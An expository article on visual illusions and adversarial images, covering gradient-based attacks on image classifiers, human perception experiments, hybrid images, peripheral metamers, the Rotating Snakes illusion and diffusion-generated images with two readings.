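# Adversarial images and illusions that exploit human visual perception

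## Illusions, adversarial examples and how their effect on people is measured

A visual illusion is a percept that differs systematically from the measurable properties of the thing in view. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a perceiver, machine or human, give a wrong answer. Philosophers and psychologists have long collected illusions. Adversarial examples for modern image-recognition networks date from 2013, and no one thoroughly tested whether they affect people until about five years later.

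The checker shadow illusion, which Edward Adelson of MIT published in 1995, is a drawing of a checkerboard with an object casting a shadow across it. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are exactly the same grey, but the square in the shadow looks far lighter, even to people who know that the two match.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) uses a photograph of a bear as its opening illustration. A classifier, a program that assigns an image a probability for each class in a fixed list, gives "bear" the highest probability. An algorithm then slightly shifts the red, green and blue values of the pixels. A person still sees a bear, perhaps with faint noise over it, but the classifier now gives "truck" the highest probability.

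People seem to misjudge the drawing, though some vision scientists deny this, and a light meter would measure it correctly. The machine gets the photograph wrong, but people get it right.

### What counts as an illusion

According to the encyclopedia entry *Perceptual illusions* (2020), an illusion is a conscious experience that systematically conflicts with reality, is much the same for different people, and persists after they learn of the mistake. The checker shadow illusion meets these criteria. Adelson, who created it, explains on the website of the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT that the light coming off a surface depends on both its paint and the illumination, so a white surface in shadow can reflect less light than a black one in full light. The visual system has to work out how light or dark the paint is. It does this partly by local contrast, since a square lighter than its neighbours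 is probably a light square. It also tends to ignore gradual changes in brightness, because shadows often have soft edges and paint usually has sharp ones. Although the visual system measures light poorly, Adelson regards the result as a success of vision because measuring light is not its purpose.

Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, goes further and argues that the word has no coherent definition, because "reality" can mean several measurable things. If it means the amount of light coming off the page, the checker shadow misleads us. If it means the reflectance of the squares, someone who looks at a real checkerboard and reports one dark and one light square is correct, and Rogers does not see why replacing the board with a picture of it should turn a correct perception into an illusion. The wording of the question also matters. The demonstration page *Adelson's Checker-shadow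 illusion* points out that visitors who have just answered which square is "brighter" were sensibly judging the material. Other researchers want to keep the word. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, reviews the criticisms and proposes a more restrictive framework. The dispute has a modest consequence for experiments: saying that viewers misjudge an image means little until the experimenter names the quantity their judgment should match.

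### What counts as an adversarial example

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the definition most relevant to work on people. It defines adversarial examples as inputs to a machine-learning model that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and calls them optical illusions for machines. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the post and coined the term, acknowledged in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the research community had no standard definition and that usage had shifted.

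Many people assume that the term "adversarial example" includes two extra conditions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues insist on leaving both out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They found in an experiment that adversarial images can sway people who see them only for an instant.

One idea they reject is that an adversarial example must produce an answer that differs from human judgment. They define it as something that causes a departure from the correct answer, whether or not people give that answer. If the test were disagreement with human judgment, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition. Their example is the task of judging whether a number is prime, which has an objectively right answer. Hurried people are probably bad at this task, and no one would want a machine to copy their guesses. Goodfellow makes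 the same point about pictures, that human labels may be the best available approximation to the truth but people have illusions too.

The other condition is that the change must be imperceptible. This would also rule out human cases in advance, since a person who switches from "cat" to "dog" has perceived something different.

An earlier paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), required that people still see the original class in an altered image. It tested this by showing 349 online participants altered handwritten digits, most of which stayed recognisable. The requirement makes sense for attacking a machine without a human noticing, but it is no use for finding out whether humans are vulnerable.

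Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, use a stricter definition. It starts with an arbitrary image i that the perceiver f correctly labels as l, and adds a perturbation δ, the set of pixel changes. The changed image i + δ is adversarial if f(i + δ) ≠ l and the size of δ stays within a small limit ε, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one the attacker chose beforehand.

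An attacker can do this to practically any photograph if the perceiver is a standard network. The word "arbitrary" therefore excludes unusually hard photographs, ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, and all known illusions, because they depend on particular images or arrangements. Wichmann and Geirhos do not call any of these adversarial, though they allow that adversarial examples might count as a new type of illusion if they worked on people. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that nobody can make people classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, which is enough to produce that answer from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They would accept that they were wrong if people given a choice between "banana" and "crocodile" chose "crocodile" with the image at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

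The looser definition is more useful for measurement because it lets an experimenter test how much a perturbation of a given size affects people. Small effects do not meet the stricter definition, which any claim that people share the machines' weakness must satisfy.

Adversarial examples are still related to illusions. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) suggests that adversarial examples may work by pushing an input away from the range of natural ones, and notes that researchers use both adversarial examples and illusions to learn how a perceiver works. But familiar illusions do not look like slightly altered photographs, and nobody found them by running an optimisation against a neural network.

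### The correct answer for an altered image

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formal definition of adversarial examples that is difficult to apply to people. It uses two functions, a ground truth g, which the book interprets as how a human would classify the image, and the classifier h under attack. An image x′ is adversarial to x if the two are within a set distance of each other, g puts both in the same class, and h classifies x correctly but x′ incorrectly. If h is also a human, no image meets this definition, because the same person would have to both keep and change the original classification of x′.

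The solution is to take the ground truth from a source better informed than the viewer under test. Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people had given the unaltered photograph and assumed that their changes were too small to alter the true class. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object, which supports the assumption, so a viewer who got only a glimpse and gave a different answer had made a mistake. This doesn't work for viewers who can look as long as they like, because no other person is better placed to judge the image. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future work would need a better standard than visual labelling by people. A further, philosophical problem is that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any physical scene, so there is no actual animal to settle what it shows. The textbook's g does have a third label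 for images that belong to neither of the classes in question.

The assumption sometimes fails in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images so that small perturbations no longer change the answer. The best network reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, about three points above the previous record. People also misclassified many of the altered images that this network got wrong. The paper calls such images invalid. Their original labels were no longer fair answers, even though the perturbations had stayed within the budget.

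When a person looks at a heavily altered picture of a dog and says "cat", they may be mistaken, or they may be reasonably describing what it now shows. The second explanation becomes more plausible as the alteration gets larger.

### Following the gradient

A classifier's probabilities change smoothly with the pixel values. Raise the red intensity of one pixel and the probability of "truck" moves by a tiny amount, up or down. The gradient is the full list of these sensitivities, one per pixel value, and anyone with access to the network's internals can compute it. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that favours "truck", computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. Elsayed and colleagues used this rule:

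xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ)) )

J is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target class, so lowering J raises that probability. The step size α was 2 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The sign function keeps only the direction of each sensitivity, and the clip operation keeps each value within ε of the original. An untargeted attack instead raises the loss for the correct class.

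Such small steps can have a large effect because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose, to simplify, that the output responds linearly and with the same strength s to each of N pixel values. Changing every value by ε in the direction that moves the output the intended way shifts the output by N·s·ε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically shifts by only about √N·s·ε. For an image with 150,528 values, the computed change is then about 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Real networks are neither linear nor uniform, so this figure is only illustrative, but the cancellation explains why a classifier can cope with random noise and still fail under a computed perturbation no larger than that noise.

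An attacker cannot compute a gradient through a human brain. Wichmann and Geirhos add that human responses are noisy and depend on what the person saw before. A person who answers "bear" also doesn't reveal how close they came to answering "truck". Attackers face the same problem with machines that output only a label. According to OpenAI, they get around it by training their own model, computing a perturbation against it, and trying that perturbation on the real target, where it very often works. The attacker's own model is called a surrogate model, and the perturbation's effect on a perceiver other than the one used to compute it is called transfer. The experiments on human viewers use the same method, with neural networks as surrogates for the viewer.

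### Two ways of measuring size

Some studies limit the change to each pixel value, using the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Others limit the change over the whole image, using the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L2 norm is the ordinary distance between two points, extended to many dimensions.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) uses the L2 norm for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount c, the L2 norm of the change is c × √150,528, or about 388c. A change of 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale is 2/255, or about 0.00784, so the L2 norm is about 3.0.

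| Change in every value (levels out of 255) | L-infinity norm (0 to 1 scale) | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 3.0 |
| 2.55 (the 1% of the crocodile conjecture) | 0.010 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 24 |
| about 20 | 0.077 | 30 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 49 |
| 255 (black to white) | 1 | 388 |

Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, at about 130. They also estimate that *random* perturbations up to a norm of 30 leave human object recognition intact. A perturbation of norm 30 is much smaller than the typical difference between two photographs, but it is not tiny, since the root-mean-square change is about 20 levels per value.

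The conversion works well only for changes spread evenly over the image. An L-infinity limit of 16 levels keeps the L2 norm to at most about 24, but an L2 limit of 30 barely restricts any single pixel. It would allow 900 values to change from 0 to 1, enough to paint a white patch of about 17 by 17 pixels on a black background. The L2 norm also grows with resolution, so the same 2 levels come to about 3.5 in an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Neither norm measures visibility. The 2024 CIFAR-10 study, following earlier critics, attributes its invalid images to such norms being a poor measure of how similar two pictures look.

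### What reaches the viewer

For a person, the size of a picture in pixels matters less than its visual angle, the angle it takes up in the field of view. A picture of width w at distance d spans 2·arctan(w/2d). The images Elsayed and colleagues used were 15.24 cm wide on a screen 61 cm away, so they spanned 14.2 degrees. At twice the distance, they would have spanned about 7 degrees.

Spatial frequency is how finely light and dark alternate. Researchers measure it in cycles per image, which stays fixed wherever the viewer stands, or in cycles per degree of visual angle, which increases as the viewer moves away. Stripes with 64 cycles across that 14.2-degree picture have 4.5 cycles per degree, or about 9 from twice the distance. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a picture and high frequencies its fine detail. The eye cannot resolve detail beyond a certain number of cycles per degree.

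The eye's resolution is high in the fovea, which covers roughly the central 5 degrees of vision, and falls off steadily towards the periphery. A classifier, however, receives every pixel equally sharp. Elsayed and colleagues point out that someone looking at the middle of a picture may therefore not see a perturbation whose effect depends on fine detail near the edge.

Experimenters also limit viewing time to make the comparison between people and networks fairer. The networks in the 2018 study processed each image in a single forward pass. In the brain, a fast forward pass through the visual areas is followed by feedback from later areas to earlier ones, and the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. People also move their eyes around a scene. Experimenters therefore show the image briefly and follow it at once with a mask, a high-contrast pattern that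 interferes with further processing. Wichmann and Geirhos describe exposures of 200 milliseconds, about one fixation, followed by a noise mask to limit feedback as far as the method allows. Brief exposure also makes a weak influence easier to detect. With unlimited time, people classify ordinary photographs almost perfectly, which hides such an influence. At 63 to 71 milliseconds, the exposures in the 2018 study, people make errors even on unaltered images, so an experimenter can see whether altered images increase the errors.

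Rogers criticizes such methods in general because perception is bound to suffer when they remove information that vision normally uses. An effect found only with flashed and masked images is evidence about those conditions, and separate experiments are needed to show that it persists in ordinary viewing.

### Forced choice and small biases

In a forced-choice experiment, participants must pick one of a fixed set of answers, guessing if necessary, so the experimenter knows that pure guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and about 11% with nine. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked a button at the centre of the screen to bring their gaze there, then saw an image about 6 degrees wide for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200. They then chose among nine labelled buttons whose positions changed from trial to trial.

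Forced-choice tasks can detect influences too weak for people to mention unprompted, but they reveal less about what people experience than the answers may suggest. Veerabadran and colleagues note that participants in their two-way task could not report that an image looked like some third thing. In another of their experiments, people saw two almost identical pictures of, say, an omelet and had to choose which looked more like a cat. Someone who picks the altered picture slightly more often than chance has shown a bias but has not reported seeing a cat.

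Detecting a small bias takes many trials. In that kind of comparison, with changes of 2 levels, the 389 participants chose in the direction of the perturbation 52% of the time. If everyone were guessing, the proportion over n trials would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 100 trials the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 52% could easily be chance. For 2,500 trials it is 1 point, which puts 52% two standard errors from chance, roughly the conventional threshold for significance. With that many trials, a true bias of 2 points would still miss the threshold about half the time, and detecting it with 80% probability takes about 4,900 trials. Twenty trials would very likely be enough to detect an influence that moved people from 50% to 90%.

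These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Trials with the same person or the same image tend to give similar results, so an experiment usually needs more trials than this. A good experiment spreads them over many people and images.

Inattention further reduces the measured effect. If a participant answers at random on a share λ of trials with k options, a true rate p is measured as (1 − λ)p + λ/k, so 10% random answers would reduce a bias of 2 percentage points to 1.8. Gaziv and colleagues estimated λ for each participant by mixing in trials that showed a plain blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention should get right, and used the estimate to correct that person's other results.

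## Images that change with viewing distance, orientation and exposure time

A printed picture can look like one thing from across a room and another at arm's length. Turning the picture, glimpsing it for a fraction of a second or looking slightly to one side can also change what a person sees. These effects have different causes. Distance changes which details the eye can resolve, while orientation changes how people interpret the picture without removing any detail.

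### Distance

A hybrid image combines the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) describes how to make one, extending a method that Schyns and Oliva had used in perception experiments since 1994. One of the paper's examples looks like a stern woman up close and an angry man from a few metres away.

The method treats each picture as a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. A filter multiplies the strength of each pattern by a gain between 0 and 1. A low-pass filter G₁ keeps the coarse patterns of picture A, and a high-pass filter, written 1 − G₂, keeps the fine patterns of picture B. The hybrid H is their sum:

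H = A · G₁ + B · (1 − G₂)

The multiplication applies to spatial frequencies, not pixels. Oliva and colleagues use Gaussian filters, whose gain falls smoothly, and define the cut-off c as the frequency at which the gain is one half. The gain at frequency f is then 2^(−(f/c)²).

One hybrid image combines a low-pass-filtered picture, A, with a cut-off of 16 cycles per image, and a high-pass-filtered picture, B, with a cut-off of 48. At 16 cycles per image, A keeps half its strength and B only about 7%. At 64 cycles, B keeps about 71% and A practically nothing. The gap between the cut-offs limits the overlap between the two filters. When they overlap heavily, the hybrid looks ambiguous even from close up.

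Distance has an effect because people see some spatial frequencies much better than others. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, define sensitivity as 1 divided by the contrast threshold, the faintest contrast at which a person can detect a pattern. Someone who needs 1% contrast to see a set of stripes has a sensitivity of 100 at that frequency. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against frequency and is shaped like an upside-down U. According to *Beauty and the beholder*, a paper on visual preference, sensitivity peaks on average at or near 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, and falls gently towards coarser patterns and sharply towards finer ones.

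Take a hybrid image 20 cm wide:

| Viewing distance | Width in visual angle | Structure at 16 cycles per image | Detail at 64 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 22.6° | 0.7 cycles per degree | 2.8 cycles per degree |
| 5 m | 2.3° | 7 cycles per degree | 28 cycles per degree |

From 50 cm, the fine detail is close to the peak of the curve. From 5 m, it is far down the steep side, while the coarse structure has crossed to the other side of the peak and is still easy to see.

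The detail at 28 cycles per degree is hard to see but not strictly invisible. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the finest pattern people could detect, using a display that slid towards or away from them. The average limit at the centre of gaze was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, since each cycle needs one light pixel and one dark one. Some of the 18 participants reached about 120 pixels per degree, or 60 cycles. At full contrast, the 64-cycle detail in the example picture would vanish at about 8.4 m for an average viewer and about 10.7 m for the sharpest-eyed. Fine detail in photographs usually has much lower contrast than the test patterns, so it disappears at a shorter distance.

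The curve doesn't explain why viewers overlook the coarse picture at close range, where it is also visible. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to perceptual grouping, the way people organise edges and blobs into objects. They made three blends of a tiger's fine detail and a cheetah's coarse structure. In the one where the head pose, eyes and mouth all align, the tiger almost completely masks the cheetah up close. Edges at one scale tend to coincide with edges at the next in ordinary scenes, but not in a hybrid, so viewers seem to treat the leftover blobs as noise or shadow. Strong symmetry or repetition in the coarse picture spoils the effect because people keep noticing the pattern. Two photographs simply laid over each other look mixed at every distance.

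The coarse picture also helps hide the fine one from a distance. Oliva and colleagues combined the fine strokes of text with a coarse text-like pattern. People could read the text only from less than a metre away, and at about two metres it was unreadable. High-pass filtered text without the coarse pattern to mask it stayed easy to read from relatively far away.

People find it almost impossible to switch between the two pictures in a good hybrid image just by trying, so they have to step forward or back. Squinting blurs the fine detail. Shrinking the image on a screen to a tenth of its width has about the same effect as standing ten times as far away, and zooming in brings the detail back.

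The switching distance should vary from person to person, since eyesight does. *Beauty and the beholder* reports that individuals' sensitivity peaked at between 2 and 6 cycles per degree. *Biometry and visual function of a healthy cohort in Leipzig, Germany* reports that sensitivity fell with age at every frequency tested, from 1.5 to 18 cycles per degree, in adults aged 20 to 69. *Factors Affecting Contrast Sensitivity in Healthy Individuals* (Karatepe, Köse and Eğrilmez, 2017) found that sensitivity to medium and fine patterns fell with age among 37 people with normal acuity. An older viewer would probably stop seeing the fine picture at a shorter distance, though these studies tested plain patterns, not hybrid images.

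### Orientation

In the 1500s Giuseppe Arcimboldo painted a basket of fruit that becomes a face when turned upside down. The fruit forms the features and the basket becomes a hat. *Diffusion Illusions* (Burgert, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a very early example of a picture with two readings.

Turning a picture through 180 degrees changes the position of each part relative to the viewer's idea of "up". People expect eyes above a nose and a nose above a mouth, and they expect fruit to rest in a basket. Arcimboldo arranged the parts to match the expectations for a face one way up and those for a basket of fruit the other way up. The eye's resolution cannot explain the change in what people see, because the rotation preserves every colour, edge and spatial frequency.

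Faces suit this trick well because they are much harder to recognise upside down, more so than most other objects. A common explanation is that people take in an upright face as a whole, including the spacing of its features, but examine an inverted face piece by piece, though psychologists still argue about the details. This difficulty helps the painter, because an inverted face among the fruit does not draw much attention.

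In the duck-rabbit, a drawing from 1892, the same projecting shape serves as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Many people can switch between the two animals without moving the page, but rotation can favor one of them. Burgert and colleagues note that turning the drawing by 45 degrees makes it look like one animal or the other.

Burgert and colleagues describe such pictures mathematically, treating each viewing condition as an operation on a single image. For example, the image must look like one thing when left unchanged and another when rotated by 180 degrees. For pictures that change with distance, filters for near and far viewing replace the rotation. Because a computer can calculate these operations, it can search for an image that meets both requirements. Diffusion models can produce new examples this way, such as a dog that turns into a sloth.

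A viewer can undo the effect simply by turning the page or phone. Those who know about the second reading can often find it without turning the image, since all of it is visible. People differ in which reading they favour, and psychologists have used drawings such as *My Wife and My Mother-in-Law* (1915), which can be seen as either a young or an old woman, to study how this preference changes with the viewer's age.

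### Exposure time

What people see in a hybrid image can also depend on how long they see it, even at a fixed distance. Oliva and colleagues summarise a experiment published by Schyns and Oliva in 1994, in which people had to identify scenes quickly. Each hybrid combined the coarse structure of one scene (below 8 cycles per image) with the fine detail of another (above 24 cycles per image). When a hybrid was shown for 30 milliseconds, people named the coarse scene, but at 150 milliseconds they named the fine one first. The participants did not realise that the pictures contained two scenes.

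People may usually process coarse information before fine, but a second experiment, from 1999, found that the task affects which information they use. Schyns and Oliva showed participants hybrid faces for 50 milliseconds and asked some questions about emotion and others about gender. For emotion, participants relied on the coarse face. For gender, they used the fine face as often as the coarse one, although the exposure was just as short. Again, participants did not report noticing a second face.

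This effect comes closer to hidden content than any other in this section. Participants looked straight at a picture, gave an answer that seemed confident, and missed one of the two scenes in it. But Oliva and colleagues do not report that the unnoticed scene changed anyone's answers.

Viewers can see the fine picture by looking for longer, and if the frame is still, they can also step back and find the coarse one. Oliva and colleagues give no figures for how much individuals differed, but the 1999 result suggests that the same person might use a different layer of the same image to answer a different question.

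### Direction of gaze

Ashraf and colleagues also measured how quickly the eye's resolution drops away from the centre of gaze. At 10 degrees to the side, the limit for black-and-white patterns was 2.3 times lower than at the centre, and the limits for coloured patterns were almost five times lower. Resolution also varied between people. At 20 degrees, the median viewer could make out 22 pixels per degree, while a viewer at the 95th percentile could make out 35.

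Peripheral vision is also subject to crowding, which means that people struggle to identify an object when other things surround it, even if they could identify it alone. One theory is that the visual system keeps only averages over patches of the periphery, and that these patches get larger further from the centre of gaze. If so, two pictures with the same averages should look identical, even if their pixels differ greatly. Researchers call such pictures metamers, a term from colour vision, where a mixture of wavelengths can look exactly like a single wavelength because both have the same effect on each of the eye's three types of cone cell.

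Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli tested the theory in 2011 with a computer model. The model divides a picture into overlapping windows and computes texture statistics in each, such as how strongly edges of different orientations occur together. Each window's width is its distance from the centre of gaze multiplied by a scaling value s, so with s = 0.5, a window 10 degrees out is 5 degrees wide. To make a metamer, the program starts with random noise and adjusts it by gradient descent until its statistics match those of the original photograph. This is nearly the reverse of an adversarial attack, since the aim is to change the pixels a lot without changing the model's output.

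People could not tell two of these synthetic pictures apart up to a scaling of about 0.5. This scaling matched the size of the patches that neurons respond to in V2, an early visual area of the brain. Many researchers took this to mean that the model captured what people see in the periphery.

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, pointed out that Freeman and Simoncelli's participants had compared synthetic pictures only with each other, never with the original photograph. Two patches of random noise can be hard to tell apart even though both are easy to tell from a photograph, so this comparison couldn't show that the synthetic pictures looked like the original. Wallis and colleagues showed eight people three pictures in a row, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. At a scaling of 0.5, every participant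 distinguished originals from synthetic versions well above the chance rate of one third.

Textures such as grass, gravel and fur were easier to imitate than faces, buildings or text. In a follow-up with four observers, Wallis and colleagues scrambled a circular patch centred 6 degrees from the point of gaze. When the patch fell on a texture, observers performed close to chance even when its radius was nearly 5 degrees. They readily saw the same kind of scrambling when it broke up objects and long edges.

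In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) tested two simpler models with pictures 53.6 degrees wide. One model averages brightness in each window. The other also averages the strength of patterns at several orientations and spatial frequencies. Like Wallis and colleagues, they found that the results depend on which pictures are compared. The table gives the critical scaling, the largest value at which people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

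| Statistics matched | Pictures compared | Critical scaling | Window width 10° from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (Freeman and Simoncelli) | two synthetic | about 0.5 | 5° |
| Texture (Wallis and colleagues) | original and synthetic, texture-like photographs | 0.36 | 3.6° |
| Texture (Wallis and colleagues) | original and synthetic, scene-like photographs | 0.22 | 2.2° |
| Pattern strength (Broderick and colleagues) | two synthetic, both started from noise | 0.25 | 2.5° |
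| Pattern strength (Broderick and colleagues) | original and synthetic | 0.065 | 0.65° |
| Brightness (Broderick and colleagues) | original and synthetic | 0.017 | 0.17° |

Broderick and colleagues suggest that synthetic pictures generated from noise end up resembling each other more than they resemble the original. When the researchers started from other photographs instead, the critical scaling for pairs of synthetic pictures fell from about 0.25 to 0.11, although only one participant, an author, did this test.

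Wallis and colleagues found that the critical scaling depended on the photograph, but in Broderick and colleagues' data it varied little, and content mainly affected how easy the differences were to see above the critical scaling. For example, synthetic versions of a woolly llama were hard to spot at any scaling, while those of New York buildings were easy to spot. The teams used different statistics, so both findings could be right.

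A photograph and a physically very different picture can still look the same to someone who keeps looking at the centre, but the windows have to be much smaller than the 2011 result suggested.

Broderick and colleagues note that their successful metamers are easy to tell from the original once a viewer moves their eyes to look directly at the outer parts, and they showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds to discourage this. Critical scaling was quite consistent across their eight observers, though some were much better than others at spotting differences above it. All eight worked in vision laboratories and had practice at such tasks, so the general public may vary more.

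### Motion in a still picture

Rotating Snakes, a pattern by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, appears to turn although nothing in it moves. It consists of rings of small patches that repeat in the order black, blue, white, yellow. Most people see the rings rotate in the direction of that sequence. A grey version also appears to turn if the patches keep their relative brightness.

In *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017) measured the speed of the illusory rotation. People moved their eyes beside a wheel that really turned and adjusted its rotation until it seemed to stand still. Cancelling the illusion took about 1 degree per second of real rotation. With some lighter greys, the illusory rotation was weaker and went the other way.

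The apparent rotation of the "Rotating Snakes" wheels comes and goes, and eye movements seem to trigger it. In *Microsaccades and Blinks Trigger Illusory Rotation in the "Rotating Snakes" Illusion*, Otero-Millan, Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2012) asked eight people to keep their eyes on a dot between two wheels, holding down a button while the wheels seemed still and releasing it when they seemed to turn. Microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye jumps that occur even when someone tries to look steadily, were more frequent before the illusory rotation started than before it stopped. This difference did not appear when the participants watched wheels that really started and stopped, so seeing motion or pressing the button is unlikely to have caused it. Blinks also triggered the illusion.

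It is less clear why a jump of the eye makes the pattern seem to rotate. One long-standing explanation is that neurons respond faster to high-contrast patches than to low-contrast ones, so when the image is suddenly refreshed, its parts reach the brain in sequence, as in real motion. Mather and Cavanagh (2025), in *Pupil dilation underlies the peripheral drift illusion*, object that these delays last only tens of milliseconds, while the illusion lasted 1 to 7 seconds in their trials. They propose that the widening of the pupil causes the illusion. After a blink, an eye movement or the appearance of a pattern, the pupil shrinks for about half a second and then widens over 2 to 5 seconds. The widening raised the light reaching the retina by about 15% on average, and the longer it took, the longer people saw motion.

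This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only four participants, two of them the authors. Exciting patterns can widen the pupil, so the illusion might partly cause the change in pupil size. Mather and Cavanagh's best reply is a film of the pattern that darkens and brightens as a pupil response would, which produces a similar rotation. This shows that a change in brightness can create the motion, but other mechanisms could still contribute. For example, Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced both the usual and the reversed rotation with a simple model of motion detectors whose output is not proportional to their input.

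The simplest way to stop the apparent motion in the rotating snakes illusion is to stare at one point without blinking for a few seconds. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision* reports that blurring the picture also weakens the motion, and Mather and Cavanagh cite earlier work in which looking through a pinhole weakened it markedly. Their theory would predict this, because a pinhole smaller than the pupil keeps the light entering the eye constant even when the pupil changes size. Kubota, Hayakawa and Ishikawa (2021), in *Dynamic perceptive compensation for the rotating snakes illusion with eye tracking*, built a system that detects large eye movements and blinks and adjusts the display to counteract the illusion. It worked better with gaze information than without, and it had to allow for differences between individuals.

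The illusion of rotation can vary greatly between people. In Otero-Millan and colleagues' experiment, one of the eight participants reported the start of rotation only three times in total. The illusion tends to weaken with age, and some people see certain patterns of this kind drift in the opposite direction.

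## How diffusion models generate images with two readings

Before 2023, most pictures with two readings took skilled drawing, like Arcimboldo's, or a careful search for two photographs whose shapes lined up, as in hybrid images. Diffusion models have made much of that work unnecessary. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, guided by a text prompt. Small changes to this process let a user type two descriptions, such as "a duck" and "a rabbit", and get a single image that fits both.

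### One denoising step

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures to which they have added known amounts of noise. At noise level t, the noisy picture is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture and ε is the noise, one independent random number per pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number αₜ is close to 1 for a nearly clean picture and close to 0 for almost pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture, the noise level and a text prompt.

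To generate a new image, the program gives the network pure noise and treats the prediction as if there were a picture underneath. From the predicted noise ε̂ it estimates the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with a smaller share of the same noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Suppose αₜ is 0.36, the next value is 0.64, and one pixel has a value of 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the network predicts noise of 0.45 for that pixel, the estimated clean value is (0.76 − 0.8 × 0.45) / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the pixel moves to 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.45, or about 0.80. The program does this for every pixel value at once and repeats the step, often several dozen times. The early steps set the rough layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

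Most systems also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. They predict the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and multiply the difference by a guidance strength, often between 7 and 10.

### Averaging the noise from several views

Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, changed this step so that one image serves two prompts. Suppose the image should show a duck when upright and a rabbit when upside down. At each step, the program makes a second copy of the noisy image and rotates it by 180 degrees. The network predicts the noise in the upright copy with the prompt "a duck" and in the rotated copy with the prompt "a rabbit". The program turns the second prediction back so that the two line up, averages them, and takes an ordinary denoising step. For N views, the combined prediction is

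ε̃ₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ⁻¹( ε_θ(vᵢ(xₜ), yᵢ, t) )

where vᵢ is the operation that produces view i, vᵢ⁻¹ undoes it, yᵢ is that view's prompt and ε_θ is the network.

Repeated averaging tends to weaken a shape that suits only one prompt, so the shapes that remain usually work in both views. In one image with three views, the same patch is a teddy bear's nose, a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

The method works only for certain views, because the network has learned to handle one particular kind of noise. Write the view as a matrix A that acts on the list of pixel values. If the view is linear, it acts on picture and noise separately and keeps their proportions:

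A·xₜ = √αₜ · A·x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · A·ε

The transformed noise A·ε must also have the same statistics as ordinary noise. Its covariance, which describes the variance of each value and the correlations between values, is A·Aᵀ. Ordinary noise has the identity matrix as its covariance, so A·Aᵀ must equal the identity, which means A must be orthogonal.

| View | What happens to the noise | Variance | Usable? |
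|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 180 degrees | Each random number moves to a new place | 1 | Yes |
| Colour inversion (multiply by −1) | Each random number changes sign | 1 | Yes |
| Doubling the contrast (multiply by 2) | Each random number doubles | 4 | No |
| Resampling halfway between pixels | Each new value averages four old ones | 1/4, with neighbours correlated | No |

Doubling the contrast is linear and easy to undo, but it makes the noise variance four times too large. Geng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to recreate "the dress", a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. They used a view that scaled pixel values by a constant, and the results had spots, which they attributed to the network treating peaks in the amplified noise as parts of the picture. A 45-degree rotation also failed when the software smoothed the result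 by blending neighbouring pixels.

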